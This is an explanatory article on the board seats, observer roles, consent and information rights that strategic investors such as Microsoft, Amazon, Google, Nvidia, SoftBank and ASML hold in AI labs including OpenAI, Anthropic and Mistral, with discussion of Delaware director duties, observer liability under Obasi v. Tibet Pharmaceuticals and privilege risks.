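# Board seats, observer roles and information rights held by investors in AI labs

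## Who owns the AI labs and what rights an investor can hold

AI labs are companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; the French company Mistral; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Building these models takes a lot of money and specialised chips. Much of both has come from large technology companies, especially Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, which received shares in return. OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that a single funding round included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

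A strategic investor is a company that invests in a lab for business reasons beyond the financial return. It is usually the lab's supplier, distributor or rival, and often all three, as Amazon and Google are to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reported that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova also compete with Claude.

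Microsoft is in a similar position at OpenAI. It received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026), which cites Microsoft's quarterly filing. A pension fund with the same shares would mostly want them to rise in value. Microsoft presumably wants that too, but OpenAI is also its customer and competitor, so it has more reasons to care what OpenAI decides and to want to know early.

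### What a board does and what directors owe

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets, large contracts and new shares, and oversees the managers who run the business from day to day. Directors decide by majority vote, so whoever can fill a majority of the seats controls the company, however small their share of the profits. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger, but do not normally manage the company. They can sell their shares if they dislike the results. Shareholders in a private company often cannot sell easily, which is one reason they bargain for special rights before investing.

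A director also has legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's for-profit company, both come under the law of Delaware, the US state where most large American companies incorporate. Delaware directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly before deciding. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and put it ahead of their own interests and those of any other employer. This includes keeping the company's secrets and not taking business opportunities that belong to it. Courts rarely second-guess an honest, informed decision, but they examine it much more closely if a director had a personal interest in it.

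These duties are the same when a particular investor picks the director. If a Microsoft executive sat on OpenAI's board, she could not lawfully vote for what suited Microsoft at OpenAI's expense, and she would normally have to step out whenever the two companies negotiated. A board seat gives an investor more power than any other single right, but it is awkward for an investor that is also the lab's supplier and rival, because the director has loyalties to both companies and owes these legal duties to the lab.

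Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that adds a public purpose to the aim of making money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, states that the company's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors more freedom, because they have a firm legal basis for turning down a profitable product on safety grounds. Under the Delaware statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are many times larger than this minimum.

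### Why a share of profits can come without a share of control

A share normally carries a vote, a claim on dividends and a claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company. A company's charter can separate these rights and give them to different people.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and 30 of them carry no vote. The owner of those 30 collects 30% of every dividend but has no say in who runs the business. Among the other 70 shares, 36 make a majority, so a person entitled to 36% of the profits can win every shareholder vote. A charter can also attach the power to appoint directors to a share that earns nothing.

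OpenAI and Anthropic both separate ownership from control of the board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the company completed its restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, so Microsoft's slightly larger stake gave it no power to choose any. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no vote.

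Siegler (2026) argues in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that technology companies are using their stakes in AI labs to hedge their own AI work, and that they stop short of control only because control would alarm regulators. He seems right about the hedging, but concern about regulators is at best half of the explanation. The labs had their own reasons to keep control away from investors and wrote those reasons into their charters.

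At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a body meant to protect a public mission chooses all or most of the directors, on the theory that ordinary shareholders would push for profit at the expense of safety. A supplier or rival that obtains a veto, a board seat or regular access to board papers can influence a lab without going through that body, and the labs depend on these same companies for chips, cloud capacity and sales.

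### The rights, from strongest to weakest

An investor can hold several of the following rights at once, and lawyers usually write each of them in a particular kind of document.

- Board seat: the investor chooses a director, who votes on whatever the board decides. The charter, or a voting agreement among the shareholders, normally fixes who may fill the seat.
- Consent right: the company cannot take a listed step, such as selling itself or issuing shares that rank ahead of the existing ones, unless the holder agrees. A veto that belongs to a whole class of shares goes in the charter; one investor's private veto goes in an investors' rights agreement or a side letter.
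- Consultation right: the company must tell the holder about a decision and hear its opinion first, and may then ignore it. Side letters and commercial contracts are the usual place.
- Observer seat: a board observer attends meetings and receives the board's papers but has no vote. This is generally a term of the investors' rights agreement or of a side letter.
- Information rights: the company sends the holder its accounts, budgets or other non-public information, normally under the investors' rights agreement.
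- Bare non-voting shares: the holder has a claim on profits and sale value, and no say beyond the few votes that the law itself guarantees. The charter creates such shares.

The ranking is rough. A lone director on a board of nine can be outvoted every time, whereas an investor with a consent right over a sale can block it. But that veto applies only to listed decisions. An observer may learn far more than a company with a consultation right, but the lab doesn't have to ask for the observer's opinion. A rival might well value six months' notice of a lab's product plans more than a vote it would rarely win.

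The choice of document affects who can read the terms and how long they last. A charter is a public filing that binds every shareholder, and changing it takes a formal vote. An investors' rights agreement is a contract between the company and its main investors as a group. It stays private unless the company has to publish it, and many of its terms typically end when the company lists on a stock exchange. A side letter is a short private contract with one investor, and outsiders may never learn that it exists.

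Commercial contracts are the easiest source of investor rights to overlook. A cloud or licensing agreement need not mention shares, so an investor could sell its whole stake and keep whatever access or influence the contract provides. Someone who reads only the charter will understand the formal votes but may well misjudge the investor's position.

### The main strategic stakes in late 2026

Figures for Anthropic are fairly reliable because it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from scattered announcements and press reports of varying quality.

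Microsoft's reported 27% stake in OpenAI is the most doubtful of the large figures. According to the Polish technology site CentrumXP, Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still gave the stake as 27%, worth $135 billion. That values OpenAI at $500 billion, roughly what it was worth in October 2025, so Microsoft seems to have carried the old figure forward. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion by issuing new shares, at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment. If Microsoft bought none of those shares, its stake would have fallen to 730/840 of 27%, or about 23.5%.

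SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) forecast that it would hold about 13% of OpenAI once it had paid in a total of $64.6 billion. The Chinese news site 每经网 reported in November, in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), that SoftBank had made the last payment on 1 October. SoftBank is mainly a financial investor, but it is a borderline strategic one because its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, presented the purchase as part of the group's own strategy for artificial superintelligence. The new shares are preferred shares, which usually rank ahead of common stock for payment and often carry their own consent rights. They convert automatically into common shares if OpenAI lists, and any preferred rights would normally end then.

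The figure for Amazon's stake in OpenAI is less well sourced, because it comes from Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, a second-hand account of a Financial Times report of 31 July 2026. Nvidia's percentage is undisclosed, but $30 billion in a company worth $840 billion after the round comes to about 3.5%. All the OpenAI percentages may have fallen slightly since then. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a further sale of shares in November, which would reduce SoftBank's stake from 13% to about 12.9%.

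None of these four investors appears to have an executive on OpenAI's board. None of the directors OpenAI names in its account of the restructuring comes from them, and the next two appointments went to the heads of Nubank and BNY, as Dina (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

Microsoft and Nvidia also own part of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put their commitments of late 2025 at $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Anthropic (2026) announced that both were then among seven companies that bought about $26.0 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside its listing. Mistral's main strategic investor is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which announced in September 2025 that it would hold about 11% and take a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. Investors in xAI now have to hold shares in the whole of SpaceX, which went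 public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia holds some SpaceX shares, according to its quarterly list of holdings, which Dina (2026) covered in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*.

In the table, "none known" means that there is no known public record of such a right, though the right may still exist.

| Investor and lab | Approximate stake and date | Board seat | Observer seat | Vote | Source for stake |
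|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27% (October 2025); perhaps 23.5% after February 2026 | None known | None since July 2024 | None on directors; otherwise undisclosed | OpenAI |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | 13% (October 2026) | None known | None known | None on directors; otherwise undisclosed | 每经网 |
| Amazon in OpenAI | 5% (July 2026) | None known | None known | None on directors; otherwise undisclosed | Insider Monkey |
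| Nvidia in OpenAI | Undisclosed; price implies 3.5% (February 2026) | None known | None known | None on directors; otherwise undisclosed | OpenAI |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% (November 2026) | None known | None known | None | Lichtenberg |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% (November 2026) | None known | None known | None | Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Undisclosed (November 2026) | None known | None known | None on its Class N shares | Anthropic |
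| Nvidia in Anthropic | Undisclosed (November 2026) | None known | None known | None on its Class N shares | Anthropic |
| ASML in Mistral | 11% (September 2025) | Seat on the strategic committee | None known | Undisclosed | ASML's announcement |
| Nvidia in SpaceX, owner of xAI | Percentage not given (August 2026) | None known | None known | Not stated | Dina |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct competitors.

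Even the firm figures for ownership depend on which shares are counted. Lichtenberg calculated that Amazon's holding in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the listing price of $83. That is closer to 11% than to 14.6% of the $1.5 trillion at which Fortune valued the company, probably because the larger valuation includes shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive but do not yet own. Amazon is one of those lenders. It holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%. However, Amazon can convert them only while its stake stays at or below 12%, a limit it could have waived for the listing but chose to keep. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Google's contract with Anthropic capped its stake at 15%.

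## Board seats and who fills them

Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, has had a partner on Anthropic's board since 2023. Amazon and Google have no one on the board, though they own far more of the company than most of its investors. Investors have to negotiate the right to a board seat, which does not come automatically with a large stake.

### How an investor gets a director

An investor negotiates its right to a board seat before it invests, and the right usually takes one of two forms. The company's charter can let the holders of one class of shares, typically the preferred shares that investors buy, elect a director by themselves. Alternatively, the main shareholders can sign a voting agreement promising to vote for whomever the investor names. The right often lapses if the investor's stake falls below an agreed size.

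The investor then nominates someone, and the shareholders elect her at a meeting or, in most private companies, by written consent. A shareholder who promised to vote for the investor's nominee and then refuses breaches a contract, and a court can order him to comply. She normally serves for a year, and the investor can then nominate her again.

In Delaware, the shareholders who can elect a director can generally also remove her without giving a reason. If a single class elected her, only that class can vote on such a removal. Her fellow directors cannot remove her.

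A director nominated by an investor has the same powers as any other director once she is elected. She has one vote, unless the charter provides otherwise. She can demand the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to her job as a director, and can sue if the managers refuse. The board chooses the members of its committees, which do much of the detailed work on accounts, pay and nominations, though the investor may also have negotiated a committee seat for her. She cannot give orders to staff or sign contracts on her own.

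### Duties to the company and ties to the investor

An investor can tell the director it chose how it would like her to vote. She is not allowed to comply if she thinks the vote would harm the company. But her career may depend on the investor, and Delaware courts take this into account.

The best-known venture capital example is *In re Trados*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 2013. Directors from several venture funds had approved the sale of a software company for $60 million. The funds and other preferred shareholders took most of the money, managers got a bonus, and the common shareholders got nothing. The court held that the fund directors had a conflict of interest because they also owed duties to their funds, so it made the defendants prove the deal was fair. The defendants won, but only because the common shares had been worthless before the sale.

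Information causes more trouble than voting for a strategic investor. A director has no general freedom to pass board papers to whoever nominated her. Delaware courts have allowed it in two situations:

- The investor put her on the board through a contractual right or its own voting power, and the company understood that she would represent it.
- She also controls the investor or owes it fiduciary duties, for example as a partner who runs the fund.

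*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) is the usual authority for letting directors share board information with the investor they represent. *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024) set a limit. An employee of the investor Carl Icahn had joined the board of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, after a contested election. Icahn's funds held a small stake and had no right to a seat, so the court would not let them use legally privileged board material in their lawsuit.

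Even when a director may share board material with the investor, the investor has to keep it confidential and cannot use it to compete with the company. A company can also forbid sharing by contract. If the director's interests openly conflict with the company's, the board can form a committee without her and keep its legal advice from her. A Microsoft executive on OpenAI's board would face such conflicts constantly, because OpenAI's talks with other cloud suppliers, its prices and its product plans all matter to Microsoft's business.

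### Who appoints OpenAI's directors

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, so investors elect none of its directors. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its own directors choose their successors.

Two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined OpenAI's board in July 2026. They sit on both the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's, and Bret Taylor chairs both, as Dina reported. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board only. OpenAI had promised California's attorney general in an October 2025 memorandum that it would appoint one such director within a year.

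According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the restructuring, the Foundation now has 11 directors, and all but Christiano and Zico Kolter also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter may attend that board's meetings as an observer. The site objects that nine people are supposed to put the mission first at the Foundation while overseeing a company seeking the highest possible valuation. The overlap also matters for outside investors, because an investor that persuades OpenAI Group's board has also persuaded nine of the 11 Foundation directors who could overrule that board.

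Directors can have financial ties to a supplier that has no seat on the board. *OpenAI Report Card* cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally own shares. Taylor also runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's commercial partners. The duty of loyalty also covers these conflicts and would normally require a director to disclose the interest and leave the decision to others, but none of the rules about investors' seats would apply to them.

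### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. One of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. The Trust can generally remove the directors it elects.

Its power comes from a single share of a special class, Class T, which has no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, named the four trustees then in office:

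- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

A fifth place was empty. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors when it announced Bernanke's appointment. Amazon and Google therefore have no formal role in choosing the trustees or the four directors.

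Holders of Class N shares also have no say in the general vote. The founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats even if every public shareholder opposes them. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its board does not need a majority of independent directors.

Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board in early 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Kreps resigned in May, and the Trust had still not replaced him as of 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). That left three Trust directors and three others, and under the charter of the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust's directors therefore could not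 have outvoted the rest of the board for at least four months.

Shareholders may also be able to override the Trust. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the listing documents as allowing the founders and employees together to do so. Holders of Class N shares are not part of that group.

### Spark Capital's director

Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at Spark, sits on Anthropic's board and is the clearest example of an investor's representative serving as a director of a leading AI lab. Spark led Anthropic's $450 million funding round in May 2023. Google invested in the same round but did not get a board seat. Spark is a financial investor that neither sells cloud services to Anthropic nor has a rival model.

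Before the listing, the holders of voting preferred shares elected Razavi as a separate class. Her position carried some power beyond her one vote. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either the preferred holders' director or 61% of all directors to approve certain decisions listed in a private agreement. On a board of five, 61% means four votes, so three directors from the Trust could not have passed such a decision alone. Anthropic had dropped this rule from its charter by September 2026. Under a narrower rule that remained, terms protecting existing investors against dilution took effect if she did not approve certain share issues, such as a new employee option plan.

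Razavi still serves on the board. Two days after the listing, Ciobanu (2026) reported in *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi* that she was its only outside investor. Anthropic's stock now consists of five classes of common shares, so the preferred class that elected her is gone. She presumably now holds one of the three seats filled by general vote.

If so, the founders could replace her at a future election without asking Spark. A contract could still protect the seat. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement among the documents filed with the prospectus, but Spark has no known right to name a director after the listing. Her position at Spark still matters for confidentiality because, as a general partner, she owes duties to the firm, which is one of the two grounds on which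 Delaware courts have let a director share information. Securities law now also bars Spark from trading on anything important that she learns before the public does.

### ASML's seat at Mistral

The main case of a strategic investor obtaining a formal place at a lab is ASML's at Mistral. In September 2025 ASML put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, and became its largest shareholder. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes $1.5 billion investment in Mistral AI*, drawing on a Reuters report, said the deal was expected to bring a seat on Mistral's board. The announced terms were weaker, with Bits&Chips reporting that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, would take a seat on the strategic committee instead.

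ASML described Dassen's seat on the committee as "an advisory role" in Mistral's future strategy and technology decisions. If that description is accurate, the committee has no power to make decisions, and Dassen can only try to persuade Mistral's managers.

The committee's name doesn't show what powers it has, though. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a flexible French company form whose articles of association can create almost any governing body and give it almost any powers. In French start-ups, a strategic committee is sometimes only advisory, but it often has to approve budgets, acquisitions or new shares in advance. ASML has announced nothing to suggest that Mistral's committee has such powers. Mistral's articles, which French law requires it to file at a public registry, would be a better guide than either company's press releases.

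Even an advisory seat is useful, because Dassen can hear about Mistral's technical plans early and argue for work that suits ASML, which planned to use Mistral's models in its own products. This is probably less of a worry than it would be if Microsoft or Google held the seat, because ASML doesn't sell AI models or rent out computing power.

### Why the largest investors have no seats

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have said little in public about why none of them has a director at OpenAI or Anthropic. Four explanations are plausible, and they fit some of the known cases better than others.

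Mission clauses best explain investors' lack of board seats at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints every director and investors cannot buy a seat. The arrangement was broadly the same when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, since a nonprofit board already controlled the company. However, it doesn't stop the Foundation from choosing a Microsoft executive. The explanation is weaker still at Anthropic, because the Trust fills only four of the seven seats, and preferred shareholders had one of the others until the listing.

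The founders' bargaining power seems to explain more at Anthropic. They found plenty of companies willing to invest without a vote, including the seven that bought Class N shares alongside the listing. But Anthropic had much less bargaining power in 2023, when it gave a seat to Spark and none to Google. A founder in that position might well prefer to give the seat to a fund that mostly wants the shares to rise in value. Mission clauses and bargaining power are also hard to separate, since founders wrote the clauses and needed investors to accept them.

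Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have good reason to refuse a board seat if a lab offered one, because US antitrust law restricts competitors from sharing directors and all three sell their own AI models. Reid Hoffman did sit on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until 2023, but as an individual and before the two companies competed so directly. ASML could accept a place at Mistral more safely because the two don't compete. Antitrust explains Nvidia's lack of a seat less well, since Nvidia publishes some AI models but mainly sells chips to the labs. It also doesn't easily explain why Microsoft had no director in 2019, when it was hardly a rival to OpenAI.

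Finally, the investors may not want the liability. A director can face lawsuits from shareholders, and her employer would have to keep her away from much of its own AI business. If an investor in a listed company deputises someone to sit on the board, US securities law can also treat the investor as a director and make it hand over profits on shares that it buys and sells within six months. None of the four companies is known to have given this reason, so it remains a guess. An investor that already has contractual rights over financing, chip deliveries and unpaid rent, as several of Anthropic's suppliers do, may also see little to gain from one vote in seven.

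## What a board observer may see and do

An investor that cannot get a board seat, or does not want one, can ask to send an observer instead. Delaware law gives observers no right to attend board meetings or read board materials, so their access depends entirely on what the investor negotiates.

Lawyers for American start-ups usually adapt model contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture funds. Its *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) contains an optional observer clause, which is a good guide to what an observer normally gets.

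### The standard clause, part by part

The clause names an investor and a minimum number of preferred shares. As long as the investor owns at least that many, the company must invite the investor's representative to board meetings. The investor chooses the representative, and the clause gives the company no veto. A lab might well want a veto, since nothing else in the clause stops a technology company that invests in it from sending the head of its own AI team.

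**Notices and papers.** The company must give the observer copies of all notices, minutes, consents and other materials that it gives the board. Consents are decisions that directors take by signing a document instead of meeting. Optional wording requires the company to send the papers promptly after the directors get them. In the previous version, NVCA (2024), the optional wording required the company to send them at the same time and in the same manner as to the directors. The difference could matter because an observer who gets a consent after the directors have signed it can no longer influence the decision.

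**Attendance.** The observer may attend all board meetings. The model does not mention committees, but *The Board Observer* (Gasaway and Winter, 2025) reports that observer contracts typically cover them too. The model also does not specify whether the observer may speak. A separate model letter (NVCA, 2020) allows an investor's representative to address the board about significant business issues after reasonable notice.

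In practice, observers often ask questions and give opinions, which can cause resentment. Kellblog's *The Proper Role of the Board Observer* gives the example of an investor that holds one of five board seats and also sends a talkative observer. The investor has 20% of the votes but accounts for two of the six people speaking (33%), and voting takes only about a minute of the meeting.

**Confidentiality.** The observer must agree to keep the information secret. The investor promises to use confidential information only to monitor its investment or make decisions about it. A cloud company could therefore use a lab's board papers to decide whether to buy more shares, but not to set the price of its own AI model. But the investor may share the information with its affiliates and wholly owned subsidiaries in the ordinary course of business, if it tells them to keep it confidential. A lab would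 struggle to prove that a rival had changed its plans because of something an observer heard.

**Exclusion.** The company can withhold any information, or ask the observer to leave for all or part of a meeting, on these grounds:

- Legal privilege: her access would be reasonably likely to damage the company's right to keep its lawyers' advice secret.
- Secrets: it would be reasonably likely to disclose trade secrets or highly confidential information.
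- Competitive harm: it would be reasonably likely to put the company at a competitive disadvantage.
- Conflict of interest: that part of the meeting relates solely to a subject on which the investor or the observer may have a conflict.
- Competitor status (optional): the investor or its representative is a competitor.

"Highly confidential information" could describe most of what a lab's board discusses. The model also does not specify who decides whether a ground applies, so in practice the company decides, and an investor that disagrees has to complain or sue.

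The law firm Nixon Peabody describes the October 2025 revision as widening the exclusions for competitive harm and conflicts. The revision clearly widens the exclusion for competitive harm, which the 2024 clause did not mention. It is less clear that it widens the one for conflicts, because it adds the word "solely", and an investor could argue that the company cannot use the conflicts exclusion for a discussion that also covers other subjects. The revision also made the exclusion of competitors optional.

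The agreement defines a competitor as anyone engaged in the company's line of business, which the parties describe in their own words. If a lab described its business as "developing and selling AI models", Microsoft, Google and Amazon would all be competitors. The definition excludes financial investors that own less than 20% of any competitor and cannot appoint directors there. The parties can name other investors that will never count as competitors, but the drafting notes include a caution about doing this for strategic investors.

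The observer's right ends immediately before the company lists on a stock exchange, because a listed company has to limit what it tells some investors privately. Under these terms, a lab that has gone public has to admit an investor's observer only if a separate contract requires it. The right also ends if the investor sells too many shares, normally ends if someone buys the company, and lapses while the investor is under sanctions.

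NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* describes its templates as starting points that each company should tailor. Investors with enough bargaining power can get better terms, often in a side letter.

### How observers differ from directors

| | Director | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Normally one | None |
| Legal duty | Care and loyalty to the company | Normally only what the contract requires |
| Information | A legal right to company records | Only what the contract grants |
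| Lawyers' advice | Generally shares the company's privilege | Generally does not |
| Liability | Lawsuits for breach of duty, and for errors in a listing document | No suits for breach of a director's duties, but possible claims for negligence, breach of contract or insider trading |
| Removal | The shareholders who elect her can generally remove her | The investor can replace her; shareholders cannot vote her out |
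| Legal costs | The company normally pays, and insures her | She or the investor pays, unless the contract provides otherwise |

The role appeals to strategic investors mainly because an observer has no legal duties and so can openly represent the investor. The drawback for the lab is that only a contract obliges the observer to keep its secrets. According to Gasaway and Winter, the NVCA model required observers to treat information in a "fiduciary manner" until the association dropped those words in 2020.

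Observers also lack some protections that directors have. If an observer faces a negligence claim for misusing confidential information, courts do not defer to her judgment as they do to directors' business judgment. A charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless mistakes typically does not cover her either. Adding her to the company's insurance may not help much, because many policies exclude lawsuits between people they cover. Her employer's insurance often protects her better, and her overall legal risk is still much smaller than a director's.

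Under insider trading law, an observer who learns something important about the company cannot trade its shares while the other side of the trade is unaware of it, and neither can the investor that sent her. Gasaway and Winter suggest that an investor that wants to be free to trade should stop its observer from attending meetings or give up the observer role.

An observer who starts to run the company may also lose her immunity from directors' duties. In English law, a "shadow director" is a person whose instructions the official directors are accustomed to follow. *The Board Whisperers* (Packin and Alon-Beck, 2024) notes that an extremely influential observer could be one and owe many of a director's duties. Delaware has no identical doctrine, but a shareholder that actually controls a board can owe duties there too. Ordinary persuasion, even if it often works, would not normally create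 these duties in either place.

### Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals

The leading American decision on the liability of observers arose from the disastrous stock market listing of Tibet Pharmaceuticals, a holding company that controlled a Chinese maker of traditional Tibetan medicines. Tibet let the investment bank that handled the listing, Anderson & Strudwick, choose two board observers. The bank chose L. McCarthy Downs, one of its managing directors, and Hayden Zou, an early investor in Tibet and the sole director of one of its subsidiaries.

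Tibet offered 3 million shares to the public at $5.50 each. Its registration statement, the disclosure document for the sale, mentioned a long-term loan. It didn't mention that the Chinese company had defaulted on a government loan and was under a judgment to repay it within 60 days. The Chinese government froze the company's assets just before Tibet filed its final prospectus, and Tibet didn't disclose that either. The Agricultural Bank of China then auctioned the assets, Nasdaq halted trading, and the share price collapsed.

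Shareholders sued Downs and Zou, among others, under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes certain people liable for errors in a registration statement even if they did not intend to mislead anyone. Those people include the directors and anyone the statement names as performing "similar functions". The shareholders had a decent argument, because Tibet had warned in its registration statement that the observers could not vote but might "significantly influence the outcome of matters submitted to the Board". The trial judge thought a jury should decide whether this made them similar to directors.

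The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed that decision 2–1. Hardiman (2019), in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, wrote for the majority that Downs and Zou differed from directors in three ways: they could not vote, their loyalty was to the bank rather than to Tibet, and their positions would end automatically without shareholders having a chance to vote them out. He wrote that a respected research analyst might also have good access to a board and influence its decisions, but no one would describe the analyst as similar to a director.

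Judge Cowen dissented, arguing that influence is a form of power. The observers received the same pay as Tibet's independent directors, which suggested to him that they did similar work. He also pointed out that an observer who persuades the board can have more effect on a decision than a director who is outvoted.

Cowen's account of how boards work seems more realistic, but the majority had the better reading of a statute that applies only to a limited list of people. The decision is also narrower than summaries of it often suggest:

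- The court considered only how the registration statement described the observers, not what they actually did.
- A person with a director's formal powers would not escape liability by using the title "observer".
- The court distinguished the rules on insiders' trading profits, under which access to inside information matters more than it does under Section 11.
- Shareholders could still sue an observer for fraud.

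*Obasi* therefore protects most observers from one severe kind of securities claim. The court did not decide what duties an observer might owe under Delaware company law, and its ruling does not bind federal courts outside the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The ruling also has no bearing on whether an observer counts as a director under antitrust law when two companies compete.

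### The risk to legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers from its opponents in court. The company can lose, or "waive", this protection by sharing the advice with an outsider. Delaware courts treat directors as joint clients with the company, so its lawyers can speak freely to them. An observer is not a joint client, so if an observer hears the advice, an opponent may be able to demand it.

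Courts have applied the rule even to people with a good reason to attend. In *Ampa v. Kentfield*, a federal court in New York held that a company had waived privilege because its outside accountant was present at a board meeting (reported in McGuireWoods, 2000). If a company's own accountant can count as an outsider, a court could easily treat an investor's employee as one too.

The law firm Stradley Ronon notes that few cases or statutes deal with observers' rights and obligations. Gasaway and Winter expect sharing legal advice with an observer to destroy privilege in most circumstances, and a cautious company will assume the same.

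Boards protect attorney-client privilege mostly by keeping the observer away from legal advice. The lawyers put their advice in a separate paper that the observer doesn't receive. The chair moves legal matters to the end of the meeting and asks the observer to leave before the board discusses them. The minutes record when the observer left, and the observer's copy omits the legal discussion. Some companies also sign a "common interest" agreement with the investor, but courts generally require the company and the investor to share a legal interest, and owning shares may not be enough. A promise of confidentiality does not normally preserve privilege either.

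Withholding privileged material could keep quite a lot of an AI lab's board papers from the observer, since a single meeting may cover legal advice on training data, the release of a new model and the terms of a cloud contract. A board could also abuse the exclusion by inviting a lawyer to a commercial discussion it wanted to hide and calling it legal advice. That would not make the discussion privileged, but the observer would have trouble finding out what she had missed.

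### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a private AI lab, rents computing power to it and sells a rival AI model. The cloud company has no director on the lab's board but can send an observer. The next board packet has five items: the annual budget, a plan to release a new model, a dispute with the cloud company over late delivery of computing power, legal advice on a copyright lawsuit, and a proposed funding round led by another cloud company.

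The loose clause here resembles one in a contract on Law Insider, a database of legal agreements. It lets the lab withhold a paper only if its outside lawyers think sharing it would harm privilege, or if a majority of the board decides in good faith that sharing it would create a conflict of interest. The lab must also tell the observer that it has withheld something and what the board decided as a result of the meeting. The strict clause is the 2025 NVCA model without the optional exclusion of competitors.

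| Item | Loose clause | Strict clause |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Receives all of it | Receives the main totals; the lab can remove rival suppliers' prices and spending on future models |
| Model release | Probably receives all of it, unless the board decides that selling a rival model is a conflict | The lab can withhold the technical details, price and launch date |
| Dispute with the cloud company | Does not receive the paper, but learns that it exists and what the board decided | Does not receive it; the lab need not tell her what the board decided |
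| Legal advice on copyright | Does not receive it, but learns that the lab withheld it | Does not receive it |
| New funding round | Probably receives it, unless the board finds a conflict | The lab can probably withhold it because of the conflict or competitive harm |

The duty to report decisions could hurt the lab in the dispute. If the board decides to sue unless the cloud company offers $200 million, the lab might have to tell the observer, which would reveal its negotiating position to the cloud company. A careful lawyer would write the duty to exclude decisions that involve a conflict of interest.

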